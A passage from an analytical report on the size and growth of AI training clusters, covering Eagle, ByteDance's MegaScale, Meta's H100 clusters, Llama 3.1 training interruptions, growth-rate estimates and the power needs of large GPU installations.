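if all of the new capacity was H100s. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month* points out that these would be spread across Microsoft's data centers. Bisson turned the same claim into "more than 30 similar supercomputers", but an amount of computing equal to 30 Eagles need not consist of 30 machines that can each train a large model. Data Center Dynamics also suggested that Eagle was the "orca" that trained GPT-4, which the dates rule out.

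The most specific account, by Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, places OpenAI's next machine in Arizona, in a building for H100s that Microsoft opened in 2023. By their account, Microsoft added a building for H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) in 2024 and two for newer chips in 2025. They estimate that the four buildings hold about 130,000 GPUs in total but give no number for the first. A quarter of the total, about 32,000, would be a poor estimate for the first building because the four opened over three years and hold three generations of chips.

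Eagle was probably part of the Arizona machine, since both accounts describe a large H100 cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2023, but neither the Top500 entry nor Microsoft's statements name the site. Russinovich's 2024 remark that OpenAI's InfiniBand network covered "tens of thousands of servers" doesn't confirm the link either. At eight GPUs each, even 20,000 servers would have 160,000 GPUs, more than SemiAnalysis estimates for Arizona a year later. If he again meant GPUs rather than servers, the machine had at least 20,000 of them by May 2024.

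HPCwire's *NVIDIA Teams with Microsoft to Build Massive Cloud AI Computer* (2022) reproduces a November 2022 statement in which Nvidia promised "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s for Azure. The statement doesn't break down the total by chip or site.

Microsoft never submitted a larger part of the machine to the TOP500. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* lists Eagle in seventh place in November 2026, with the same score as in 2023.

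### ByteDance's run on 12,288 GPUs

The largest GPU training job that any company had described in detail by early 2024 ran on 12,288 GPUs, none of them H100s. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the job and the software that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses to train its language models. In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model, the software reached 55.2% utilisation, compared with about 41% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in the same test.

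Jiang and colleagues say only that their cluster used Nvidia's Ampere generation of GPUs, which means either A100s or A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Both have a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. The cluster's peak was therefore 3.8 EFLOP/s, about a quarter of Eagle's, and the job sustained 2.1 EFLOP/s.

To show where the improvement came from, they added their changes one by one in a smaller test on 256 GPUs, where utilisation rose from 47.7% to 65.3%:

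| Change | Gain in utilisation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Letting the two parts of each layer run side by side, and limiting how far back in the text each token looks | 5.6 |
| Sending data while the GPUs are still calculating | 6.2 |
| Faster code for individual operations | 1.7 |
| Other fixes, such as loading training data in advance | 1.1 |
| A batch three times as large, with a training method that tolerates it | 3.0 |

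The first change alters the model, so a developer who keeps the usual design doesn't get that part of the gain. The last change depends on LAMB, a technique related to LARS, which Tencent had used for its ImageNet record.

ByteDance also used the software for a real training run, training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on several trillion tokens. The run took several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, and the job restarted more than 100 times. The software detected and repaired over 90% of the faults without human help. Finding a fault and testing the servers took less than 10 minutes on average, and training then caught up with its earlier position within 15 minutes. More than 90% of the run's time went to useful training.

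Some problems slowed the job without stopping it. A few servers took about 10% longer than the others to do the same calculation, and all the other GPUs had to wait for them at each step. Removing those servers raised utilisation by 0.7 percentage points. In other runs the whole job gradually slowed down even though the calculations took no longer. Jiang and colleagues traced this to routine housekeeping in the software, which interrupted different GPUs at different moments. The GPUs drifted further out of step, and each exchange of corrections had to wait for the last GPU.

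### Meta's two clusters of 24,576 H100s

On March 12, 2024, Meta announced two clusters with 24,576 H100s each. One uses Ethernet and the other InfiniBand, both with links of 400 gigabits per second, so that Meta could compare the two on a large scale. Each cluster has a peak of

24,576 × 989 TFLOP/s = 2.43 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 24.3 EFLOP/s

almost five times that of the Research SuperCluster. *Meta's H100 clusters* estimates a Linpack score of 957,700 PFLOP/s for each. The unit must be a slip for TFLOP/s, since Eagle's speed per GPU would give 958 PFLOP/s. That would have been enough for second place in the Top500 of November 2023.

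*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models it trained there, describes how the Ethernet cluster is built. Each rack holds two servers with eight GPUs each, and 192 racks make up a pod. Eight pods in the same building make up the cluster:

16 × 192 × 8 = 24,576 GPUs

The Ethernet cluster is therefore a single site by any definition. If the InfiniBand cluster is on the same campus, which is unknown, the site had 49,152 H100s and a peak of 48.6 EFLOP/s.

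Within a pod, all GPUs can use their full 400 gigabits per second at the same time. Between pods, the network has only a seventh of that capacity, or about 57 gigabits per second per GPU if all of them send at once. This saves many switches and cables, but the software has to keep most traffic within pods.

In Meta's initial tests, small clusters reached over 90% of the ideal communication bandwidth, while large ones varied between 10% and 90%. Meta changed its scheduling software to take the network's layout into account when placing jobs, and adjusted how data travels between switches. The large clusters then reached 90% as well. The time needed to start a job, which had sometimes been hours, fell to minutes.

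#### When they began running

Meta has not given a start date for either cluster. It wrote in the announcement that it was already training Llama 3 on the Ethernet cluster, so at least that one was in use by March 12. Epoch AI uses the first confirmed date, so the Ethernet cluster would count as a 2024 cluster.

Meta must have begun building the clusters well before March, because it had to install 3,072 servers in each and find and fix network problems before it could train a large model. Many of the GPUs were probably in place by the end of 2023, but all 24,576 in either cluster may not have been working together by then.

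The release of the smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024 doesn't settle the question. Meta trained these over InfiniBand, and Bisson gives the 70-billion-parameter model's training time as 6.4 million GPU-hours. The whole InfiniBand cluster could have done that in

6.4 million ÷ 24,576 ≈ 260 hours, or 11 days

so the run could have taken place entirely in 2024.

Meta's clusters still belong with those of 2023 because they used that year's chips and Meta was almost certainly building them by then. They are also the first H100 clusters whose owner disclosed both the exact number of GPUs and a leading model trained on them. The next large increase in size came later in 2024, when xAI built its 100,000-GPU Colossus.

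The announcement also contains two larger, company-wide numbers. Meta aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and total computing power equal to nearly 600,000 H100s. By August 2025, its Nvidia GPUs alone equaled more than 600,000 H100s, according to *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025), but they were spread across dozens of data centers.

### Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs

The largest model Meta trained on these clusters was Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times that of GPT-3 and 1.8 times SemiAnalysis's estimate for GPT-4. At six operations per parameter per token, that compute corresponds to training on 15.6 trillion tokens.

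The training ran on up to 16,384 GPUs, two thirds of the Ethernet cluster. The eight GPUs in each server shared the work of each layer, as in Megatron-LM, and 16 servers in sequence held the model's 126 layers. One copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, so the job had room for 128 copies. Each copy could fit inside one pod, which had space for 24 and a fast internal network. The slower links between pods then had to carry only the corrections exchanged between copies, which can be sent while the calculations continue.

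Utilisation fell as the job grew:

| GPUs | Copies of the model | Tokens per passage | Speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 128 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the number of GPUs, so each copy processed 16 passages per step instead of 32. This increased the time that servers spent waiting for one another. At the start of a step, the last of the 16 servers has nothing to do until the first passage has gone through the other 15, and at the end the situation is reversed. The waiting time, relative to the time spent working, is

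(16 − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where M is the number of pieces into which each copy's share of the batch is cut. V is the number of separate groups of layers on each server. Splitting a server's layers into several groups shortens the wait because the first pieces reach the last server sooner. With half as many passages there are half as many pieces of a given size, and the waiting time doubles.

In the final stage, Meta trained on passages 16 times as long as before and split each one across 16 groups of GPUs, because passages that long did not fit on one group.

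If the whole run had taken place on 16,384 GPUs at 400 TFLOP/s each, it would have lasted

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (16,384 × 4.0 × 10^14) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

without interruptions. More than 90% of the time went to useful training, so the real length would have been at most 75 days. The part of the run on 8,192 GPUs would add to this, but Meta does not say how long that part was.

#### 466 interruptions in 54 days

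Meta published a count of everything that stopped the job during 54 days of the run. There were 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
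| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Unknown | 7 | 2% |

These shares are based on the counts Meta lists for 18 causes. Meta gives the GPU share as 58.7%, apparently because of an error in one line. That line lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the mistake, since the 18 counts add up to 419.

An unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average. At the failure rate of the Research SuperCluster, a job of this size would have failed every 1.8 hours, so the new cluster did better than the old one. Its 2,048 servers averaged

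419 ÷ 54 ÷ 2.048 ≈ 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day

compared with 6.5 on the SuperCluster. Per chip, the 268 GPU problems amount to one for every nine years that a GPU runs. That would be acceptable in a single server, but with 16,384 GPUs it means five a day.

Meta lost little time to each interruption. If at most 10% of the 54 days went to waste, the average loss was no more than

0.1 × 54 × 1,440 ÷ 466 ≈ 17 minutes

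including the work that the job had to repeat. Engineers had to step in to a significant extent only three times. During the two months of OPT-175B's training, on a sixteenth as many GPUs, they had restarted the job by hand at least 35 times.

Frequent saving helped. Each GPU had at most 4 gigabytes to save, or about 66 terabytes for the whole job. The storage system could write that in nine seconds at its peak speed of 7 terabytes per second, which is less than half the speed of the SuperCluster's storage.

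Six of the interruptions came from chips that silently produced wrong numbers. This happened about once every nine days, roughly as often as the Gemini Team expected. The job also ran 1% to 2% slower or faster depending on the time of day, because the GPUs adjusted their speed in the midday heat.

### The largest cluster at the end of 2023

The answer depends on how much evidence one requires:

| Evidence | Largest cluster | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (EFLOP/s) |
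|---|---|---|---|
| Public test of the whole machine | Eagle | 14,400 H100s | 14.2 |
| Published training run, probably in 2023 | ByteDance's cluster | over 10,000 Ampere GPUs | over 3.1 |
| Announced by its future user | Inflection's cluster | 22,000 H100s | 21.8 |
| Offered to cloud customers | Google's A3 | up to 26,000 H100s | up to 25.7 |
| In use by March 2024, start date unknown | Meta's Ethernet cluster | 24,576 H100s | 24.3 |

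The table covers company-built clusters whose GPU counts are public. Eagle is the only one of the H100 machines known to have worked at its stated size before the end of the year, so 14,400 H100s is the best-supported figure for the largest cluster of 2023. That figure is likely to be too low, because Microsoft was still expanding the machine around Eagle, and either of Meta's clusters would have been 70% larger than Eagle if Meta had finished it by December. Between the two companies, Microsoft has the stronger claim for 2023, because it had at least 14,400 H100s running as one system in November, and the first confirmation that Meta's were in use came four months later.

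## How fast the largest cluster grew

From the end of 2016 to the end of 2023, the peak speed of the largest known cluster of AI chips rose almost 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the nine doublings had happened by June 2018, when the US Department of Energy opened Summit, and the number of chips in the largest cluster has risen little since then. Companies' clusters fell far behind the largest one in 2018 and caught up only in late 2023.

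### The record in each year

The table lists the fastest machine running at the end of each year, judged by peak 16-bit speed. Each entry gives the number of chips, the peak speed in PFLOP/s and a grade of evidence. "Tested" means a public benchmark or a published training run used all or nearly all of the chips. "Stated" means the owner gave the size, and "inferred" means outsiders worked out the size or the date.

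| End of | Any machine | Company-owned | Tied to a named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SaturnV: 992 P100s, 21 (tested) | SaturnV: 992 P100s, 21 (tested) | none |
| 2017 | Piz Daint: about 5,300 P100s, 111 (inferred) | MN-1: 1,024 P100s, 22 (tested) | MN-1, ResNet-50: 1,024 P100s, 22 (tested) |
| 2018 | Summit: 27,648 V100s, 3,456 (tested) | TPU v3 pod: 1,024 TPU v3s, 126 (tested) | Tencent, ResNet-50: 2,048 P40s, no comparable peak (tested) |
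| 2019 | Summit | SuperPOD: 1,472 V100s, 184 (tested) | SuperPOD, BERT-Large: 1,472 V100s, 184 (tested) |
| 2020 | Summit | Microsoft's machine for OpenAI: 10,000 V100s, 1,250 (stated) | the same machine, GPT-3 (stated) |
| 2021 | Summit | Meta's older research cluster: 22,000 V100s, 2,750 (stated) | Selene, Megatron-Turing NLG: 4,480 A100s, 1,400 (stated) |
| 2022 | Frontier: 37,632 MI250Xs, 14,400 (tested) | Google's Oklahoma hub: 32,768 TPU v4s, 9,000 (stated) | Microsoft's Iowa machine, GPT-4: about 25,000 A100s, 7,800 (inferred) |
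| 2023 | Frontier | Eagle: 14,400 H100s, 14,200 (tested) | the Iowa machine (inferred) |

Several entries are judgement calls. Piz Daint may already have been ahead of SaturnV in 2016, and its 2017 size comes from a run that Kurth and colleagues published a year later. Summit keeps the record for 2021 only if OceanLight's processors don't count as AI chips. Pilz and colleagues were also unsure about the processors but included the machine, so OceanLight is first on their list in June 2021. Meta's older cluster had 22,000 GPUs by January 2022 and may have reached that size years earlier. The company column leaves out the enlarged SaturnV of 2017, which Nvidia may not have finished that year, and Meta's two H100 clusters, which may not have been running before 2024.

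The last column gives the size of the whole machine, even if the model used only part of it. It excludes the climate network that ran on almost all of Summit, because that was an experiment in scale rather than a released model.

The yearly growth between two rows is

(later peak ÷ earlier peak)^(1 ÷ number of years)

For machines of any kind, this gives (14,400 ÷ 21)^(1/7) ≈ 2.5. The other rates follow in the same way:

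| | Speed, 2016–2023 | Speed, 2020–2023 | Chips, 2016–2023 | Chips, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Company-owned | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Tied to a named model (from 2017) | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Over the full seven years, the speed record for company machines grew as fast as the overall record, but only because both columns start with SaturnV and end with machines of nearly equal speed. Between those dates, the growth rates differed widely. Summit was about 30 times as fast as Piz Daint, and after it opened, the overall record grew by only a third a year until the end of 2023. The company record grew 2.6-fold a year over the same five years.

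The Department of Energy bought Summit for many kinds of scientific research, and in 2018 no company had a model that needed such a machine. That changed with GPT-3 and the first commercial products built on language models. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which more investment led to better models, which attracted users and then more investment. Governments had no similar reason to increase their budgets.

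Which clusters can be tied to a model depends on what developers disclose. Google's Oklahoma hub and Eagle were both faster than the Iowa machine, but nobody has publicly linked either one as a whole to a particular model. This record therefore shows no growth in 2023, even though companies were adding chips quickly that year.

### Why the number of chips hardly rose after Summit

Frontier had only 36% more chips than Summit, and each of Meta's H100 clusters had 11% fewer. The increase in speed came almost entirely from better chips, which also cost much more. Pilz and colleagues give the hardware cost of all three machines in 2025 dollars:

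| Machine | Chips | Peak (EFLOP/s) | Hardware cost | Cost per chip, with its share of servers and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,648 | 3.5 | $200 million | $7,200 |
| Frontier | 37,632 | 14.4 | $600 million | $16,000 |
| One Meta H100 cluster | 24,576 | 24.3 | $900 million | $37,000 |

Meta's cluster cost four and a half times as much as Summit and was seven times as fast. If a chip and its share of the machine still cost $7,200, $900 million would have bought 125,000 of them. (The database page that accompanies the paper gives Frontier's cost as $200 million, probably by confusion with Summit.)

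Part of the rise in price per chip is due to who was buying. National laboratories get large discounts, and The Next Platform has suggested that Oak Ridge paid about half the usual price for Summit's GPUs. Companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as the laboratories. Faster chips also have an advantage over more chips, because a job on fewer chips loses less time to communication and failures.

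The same pattern shows up if the comparison starts with the machine that trained GPT-3. From 10,000 V100s in May 2020 to 24,576 H100s at the end of 2023, assuming that Meta's cluster was ready by then, the number of chips grew by

(24,576 ÷ 10,000)^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.3-fold a year

while peak speed grew 2.3-fold a year.

Ranking clusters by number of chips would give a different record, because it would include machines with many slow chips. The Oklahoma hub had more chips than Eagle, and Google's speed test of November 2023 used 50,944 TPUs, though they may not all have been at one site.

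### The regression of Pilz and colleagues

A growth rate calculated from two record holders depends heavily on those two machines. In a study published in April 2025, Pilz and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting a trend to many machines. They started with 389 systems that they were fairly sure existed and that began operating between January 2019 and the end of February 2025. From these they took the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest, by peak 16-bit performance, on the day each began operating. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of each quantity against the starting date, so the slope gives a constant rate of growth.

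The table gives the yearly growth factors, with 90% confidence intervals:

| | Leading machines | Leading company machines |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) |
| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) |
| Speed per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) |
| Hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 2.06 (1.88–2.26) |
| Speed per dollar | 1.36 (1.29–1.42) | 1.33 (1.28–1.39) |

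The largest cluster's speed grew 2.54-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing about 1.60-fold a year. Companies relied more on adding chips. About two thirds of the growth in speed came from bigger budgets and one third from cheaper computing.

The leading machines of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold a year (1.6 to 2.2). If the public and private rates were really the same, a gap this wide would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference adds up quickly. Six years at 2.7-fold multiplies speed by almost 390, and six years at 1.9-fold by 47. (The database page has similar figures, 2.7 and 1.8, for something else: the total computing power that each sector has installed.)

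For comparison, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of the fastest machine in the Top500 grew only 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023, according to an analysis that Pilz and colleagues cite.

#### Why the trend starts in 2019

Pilz and colleagues used about 80% fewer search terms to look for machines from before 2019. They wanted those machines only to establish which ten were the fastest when their study period began. Even so, they found several from 2017 and 2018 that were far above the later trend. They couldn't tell whether these remained the largest machines until 2021 or whether their search had missed larger ones that came later.

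The regression counts a machine only from the date it started, so its 57 machines don't include Summit and Sierra, which opened in 2018, and the trend begins with the smaller machines that came after them. Pilz and colleagues expect that including the earlier machines would lower the growth rate for chips. It would very likely lower the rate for speed too, because Summit was far above the trend line in both.

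Their own list of record holders shows how much this matters. From Summit in June 2019 to Meta's H100 cluster in June 2024, the record grew

(24.3 ÷ 3.46)^(1/5) ≈ 1.5-fold a year

The 2.5-fold rate is how fast newly built leading machines improved, while the record rose much more slowly because it started so high.

#### What the last months added

The study also covers more than a year after 2023. By March 2025 the leading machine was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a peak of 198 EFLOP/s, eight times that of Meta's cluster. Including Colossus raises the record's growth since June 2019 from 1.5-fold to 2.0-fold a year. A regression ending in December 2023 would have excluded Colossus and every other machine from 2024, so the rate for 2019 to 2023 may not be 2.5-fold.

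Growth has been faster still since then. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known site at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, 61 times one of Meta's 2024 clusters. That is growth of roughly fourfold a year from the end of 2023, but the newer figure counts all the AI chips at a site, including those that run finished models. Epoch AI has replaced the older database with one that tracks data centers, so the two trends can't simply be joined.

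### Training compute grew faster than clusters

A better-known set of growth rates describes training compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is

2^(12 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 11.5-fold a year

which OpenAI rounded to ten. (AI Impacts quotes an earlier wording with 3.5 months, or 10.8-fold.) In total, compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero.

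OpenAI measured compute per model instead of the capacity of the biggest data center because it expected compute per model to be a better guide to a model's capability. Where possible, it counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the amount of training. Otherwise, it worked from the number of GPUs and the length of the run, assuming a utilisation of about a third. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

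OpenAI estimated the compute used in Zoph and Le's network search at Google in two ways. Counting operations gave 22 PFLOP/s-days, and counting GPU time gave 31. Both figures are totals for 12,800 separate networks, so neither shows how large Google's cluster was.

#### The end of the 2018 trend

The compute used in the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months at about the time OpenAI published that trend. The online note *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that it doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend would have produced about ten doublings.

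Such fast growth was possible because early experiments used little hardware. According to OpenAI, most of the leading results of 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and those of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. A company could make a training run ten times larger by using more of the GPUs it already owned. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that this stopped working at around 10^22 FLOP, beyond which growth required large dedicated clusters and better chips.

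In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold a year as the best summary of recent growth in training compute. The rate varies with the choice of models and dates:

| Models | Period | Yearly growth (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest at any time, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) |
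| Ten largest language models at any time | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) |

The current Epoch AI figure for leading language models since 2020 is fivefold a year, with an interval of four to six.

Epoch AI tested its growth rate by extrapolating from GPT-3 to the largest model of March 2023. Fourfold growth a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and fivefold gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, falls between the two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that estimate is probably based on the leaked figures.

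#### Where the difference comes from

Leading clusters became 2.5 times as fast each year, and training compute grew four- to fivefold. Longer runs explain most of the difference. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into the number of chips in a run, the speed of each chip and the length of the run:

1.69 (chips) × 1.41 (speed per chip) × 1.53 (length) ≈ 3.6-fold a year

The first two factors multiply to 2.4, which is almost the growth rate of the clusters. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the increase, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

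The product is lower than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different facts about different models. Among the models for which Epoch AI had all three numbers, the product grew 4.3-fold, close to the direct measurement. Better utilisation may have added about 10% a year, but only 22 of the models had a utilisation estimate.

Pilz and colleagues reach a similar result by multiplying 3.0-fold growth in the speed of company clusters by 1.4-fold growth in the length of runs, which gives 4.2-fold. The 3.0 is higher than their usual figure of 2.7 because it uses each chip's peak speed at its fastest precision, including 8-bit. Developers trained mostly in 16-bit for much of the period, so runs could not have used all of that extra speed. Using 2.7 instead gives 3.8-fold, which is still close to the measured trend.

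Epoch AI calculates that training runs should not last more than about nine months, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. If runs keep getting longer at the rate Epoch AI projects, the largest will reach that limit around 2027. After that, training compute could keep growing at the same pace only if developers used more chips for each run, at one site or several.

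### How much larger the clusters were than the runs required

From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the peak speed that the largest training runs required. Pilz and colleagues calculated the required speed from each run's compute and length, assuming 40% utilisation.

This margin doesn't account for the experiments that precede a final run, or for companies dividing their machines among many teams. The speed required for training runs grew 3.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the machines' 3.0-fold. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would halve the margin in about five and a half years.

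The tenfold margin doesn't hold for every record model. The same calculation for four runs gives:

| Run | Length (days) | Peak speed required (EFLOP/s) | Largest company machine at the time (EFLOP/s) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 15 to 59 | 0.6 to 0.15 | 1.25 | 2 to 8 |
| GPT-4, leaked figures | 95 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 21 | 0.76 | 9.0 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75 | 15 | 24.3 | 1.7 |

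The range for GPT-3 covers runs that used between a quarter and all of Microsoft's machine. LLaMA 65B, which was large but far from the record, fits the tenfold rule well. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 needed more than half the speed of the largest company machine known at the time.

Pilz and colleagues count GPUs at their 8-bit peak. Doing the same here would at most double these margins, so their tenfold figure probably describes the average of many large runs. An outsider who multiplied GPT-4's requirement by ten would have expected a 65-EFLOP/s machine in 2022, but no known machine came near that until 2024.

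### The growth of cost

The hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year, but few companies publish what they pay. Where there was no reported cost, Pilz and colleagues took the latest known price of the chip and applied fixed multipliers:

cost = chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The 1.64 covers the rest of the server, the 1.23 covers the network between servers, and the 0.85 is a 15% discount for large orders. Together they add 71% to the price of the chips. The estimate for any one machine should be within a factor of three of the actual cost nine times out of ten. An error that affects all machines equally doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that changes over time does. For instance, if the largest buyers got better discounts over time, actual costs grew more slowly than 1.9-fold.

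The cost of training a model rose faster than the cost of a cluster. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. For each model, they count only the cost of the part of the hardware's life that it uses up, plus energy and staff. A longer run uses up more of the same hardware, so training can become more expensive even if the cluster doesn't. Staff costs, which aren't part of a cluster's price, have also risen. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

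### How sensitive the rates are

Many starting dates are uncertain by several months. Microsoft's machine for OpenAI is a good example, since its own executives have dated it to both 2019 and 2020. The table shows what happens to three yearly growth rates if the first machine started six months earlier or later:

| Comparison | As dated | Six months earlier | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, SaturnV (November 2016) to Eagle (November 2023) | 2.54 | 2.39 | 2.73 |
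| Speed, Microsoft's machine for OpenAI (May 2020) to Eagle | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.25 |
| Chips, Microsoft's machine for OpenAI to a Meta H100 cluster (December 2023) | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

The choice of dates affects growth rates more over short periods. The 2.3-fold rate given earlier for company machines from 2020 to 2023 is higher than the 2.00 here only because it uses year-end dates, which count a machine announced in May as if it had started in December.

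The choice of machines matters much more. One could start in 2017 with Google's TPU v2 pod, which had a peak of 11.5 PFLOP/s, and end with one of Meta's H100 clusters:

24,300 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 2,100, and 2,100^(1/6) ≈ 3.6-fold a year

Larger machines than the pod existed in 2017. Starting with MN-1 instead gives growth of 3.2-fold a year, and starting with Piz Daint gives 2.5-fold. If Nvidia had finished the enlarged SaturnV that December, starting with it would give 1.8-fold. All four calculations, including the one that starts with the pod, cover the same six years.

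The record before 2017 is even less certain. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* sets a minimum speed of 10^16 FLOP/s for machines from before 2017 and describes this as roughly 1% of the fastest machine's speed. That implies a machine of about 1 EFLOP/s in 2016, almost fifty times as fast as SaturnV. The minimum applies to speed at any precision, so the 1 EFLOP/s may be for 8-bit or other arithmetic, while SaturnV's figure is for 16-bit. If the machine did reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the largest cluster grew 1.5-fold a year from 2016 to 2023 instead of 2.5-fold.

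Later clusters have less effect, but still a noticeable one:

- Replacing Eagle with a Meta H100 cluster raises the growth of company machines from 2016 to 2023 from 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold a year.
- Without the Iowa machine, whose size comes from a leak, the largest cluster tied to a model in 2023 is Meta's Research SuperCluster, with 5.0 EFLOP/s. Growth since GPT-3's machine then falls from 1.8-fold to 1.6-fold a year.
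- Counting OceanLight's 108,544 processors as AI chips raises the growth of the chip record between 2018 and 2023 from 6% to 31% a year.

Outliers also affect estimates of how fast training compute grew. When Epoch AI put AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero back into its data, the estimated growth rate after 2018 fell from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. The two programs used so much compute for their time that including them makes growth look faster before them and slower after them, much as Summit does for clusters.

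Fitting a line through all eight company machines in the year-by-year table makes the result depend less on the first and last machines. The fitted growth rate is 2.8-fold a year, near the top of the interval that Pilz and colleagues found for company machines in a later period. Company growth stays between two- and threefold a year under most of these changes. The rate for the overall record is less stable because so much of the growth comes from one government purchase in 2018.

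## Electric power and the distance to a gigawatt

A cluster of 24,576 H100s, the size of each of the two that Meta announced in March 2024, needs about 40 MW when every chip runs at full power, or 4% of a gigawatt. The first AI site to reach a gigawatt did so in 2026, in March or October depending on whether the total includes power for cooling.

### From chips to megawatts

Few owners publish power figures. Pilz and colleagues found one for only 15% of the machines in their data and calculated the rest:

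facility power = chips × rated power per chip × 2.03 × PUE

A chip's rated power is the most that the manufacturer expects it to draw for a sustained period. Pilz and colleagues took the factor of 2.03, which covers the rest of the computers and the network, from the specifications of one Nvidia H100 server and applied it to all machines. They estimated the PUE of AI data centers by subtracting 0.29 from the US average for all data centers, which gives 1.20 for 2020, 1.17 for 2022 and 1.14 for 2023.

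The table separates chip power, computer power (IT power), and facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and the electricity lost in power conversion.

| Cluster | Rated power per chip (W) | Chip power (MW) | Computer power (MW) | PUE | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 V100s, 2020 | 300 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 1.20 | 7.3 |
| 25,000 A100s, 2022 | 400 | 10.0 | 20.3 | 1.17 | 23.8 |
| 24,576 H100s, 2023 | 700 | 17.2 | 34.9 | 1.14 | 39.8 |

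The wattages are Nvidia's usual ratings for the versions of these chips used in eight-GPU servers. The power in the first row is higher than the 6.7 MW given earlier for OpenAI's V100 machine because the earlier figure used the site's reported PUE of 1.10.

Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, which would be 24 to 32 MW for the H100 cluster.

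### How well the formula works

Summit is the best test among the older machines, because its power of 13 MW is on record. The formula gives

27,648 × 300 W × 2.03 = 16.8 MW

for the computers, and 21 MW for the facility at the 2018 PUE of 1.26. Even if the 13 MW leaves out cooling, the estimate is 30% too high.

The discrepancy probably comes from the factor of 2.03. Summit's 13 MW is only 1.57 times the rated power of its GPUs. Nvidia's 2016 DGX-1 server needed at most 3.2 kW for eight 300-watt P100s, a ratio of 1.33 excluding the network. A factor based on an H100 server therefore seems to overstate the power of older machines. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database that continues the study, uses 1.82 instead, which lowers the estimates to 15.1 MW for Summit's computers and 36 MW for the H100 facility.

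Frontier provides a looser check on the formula. Its commonly quoted power of about 21 MW is an average during the Linpack benchmark. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power is typically 1.5 times such an average, so Frontier's computers might need 32 MW at most. The formula gives 43 MW, about a third more, using the usual rating of 560 watts for each of Frontier's 37,632 chips.

For the 25,000 A100s in Iowa, the formula's 20.3 MW is close to the 19 MW of Ontiveros and colleagues, which may not be an independent figure. It covers only part of a building, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium* estimates that the whole building has 48 MW of IT power. Anyone who knew only that number, and assumed that A100s filled the building, would have arrived at

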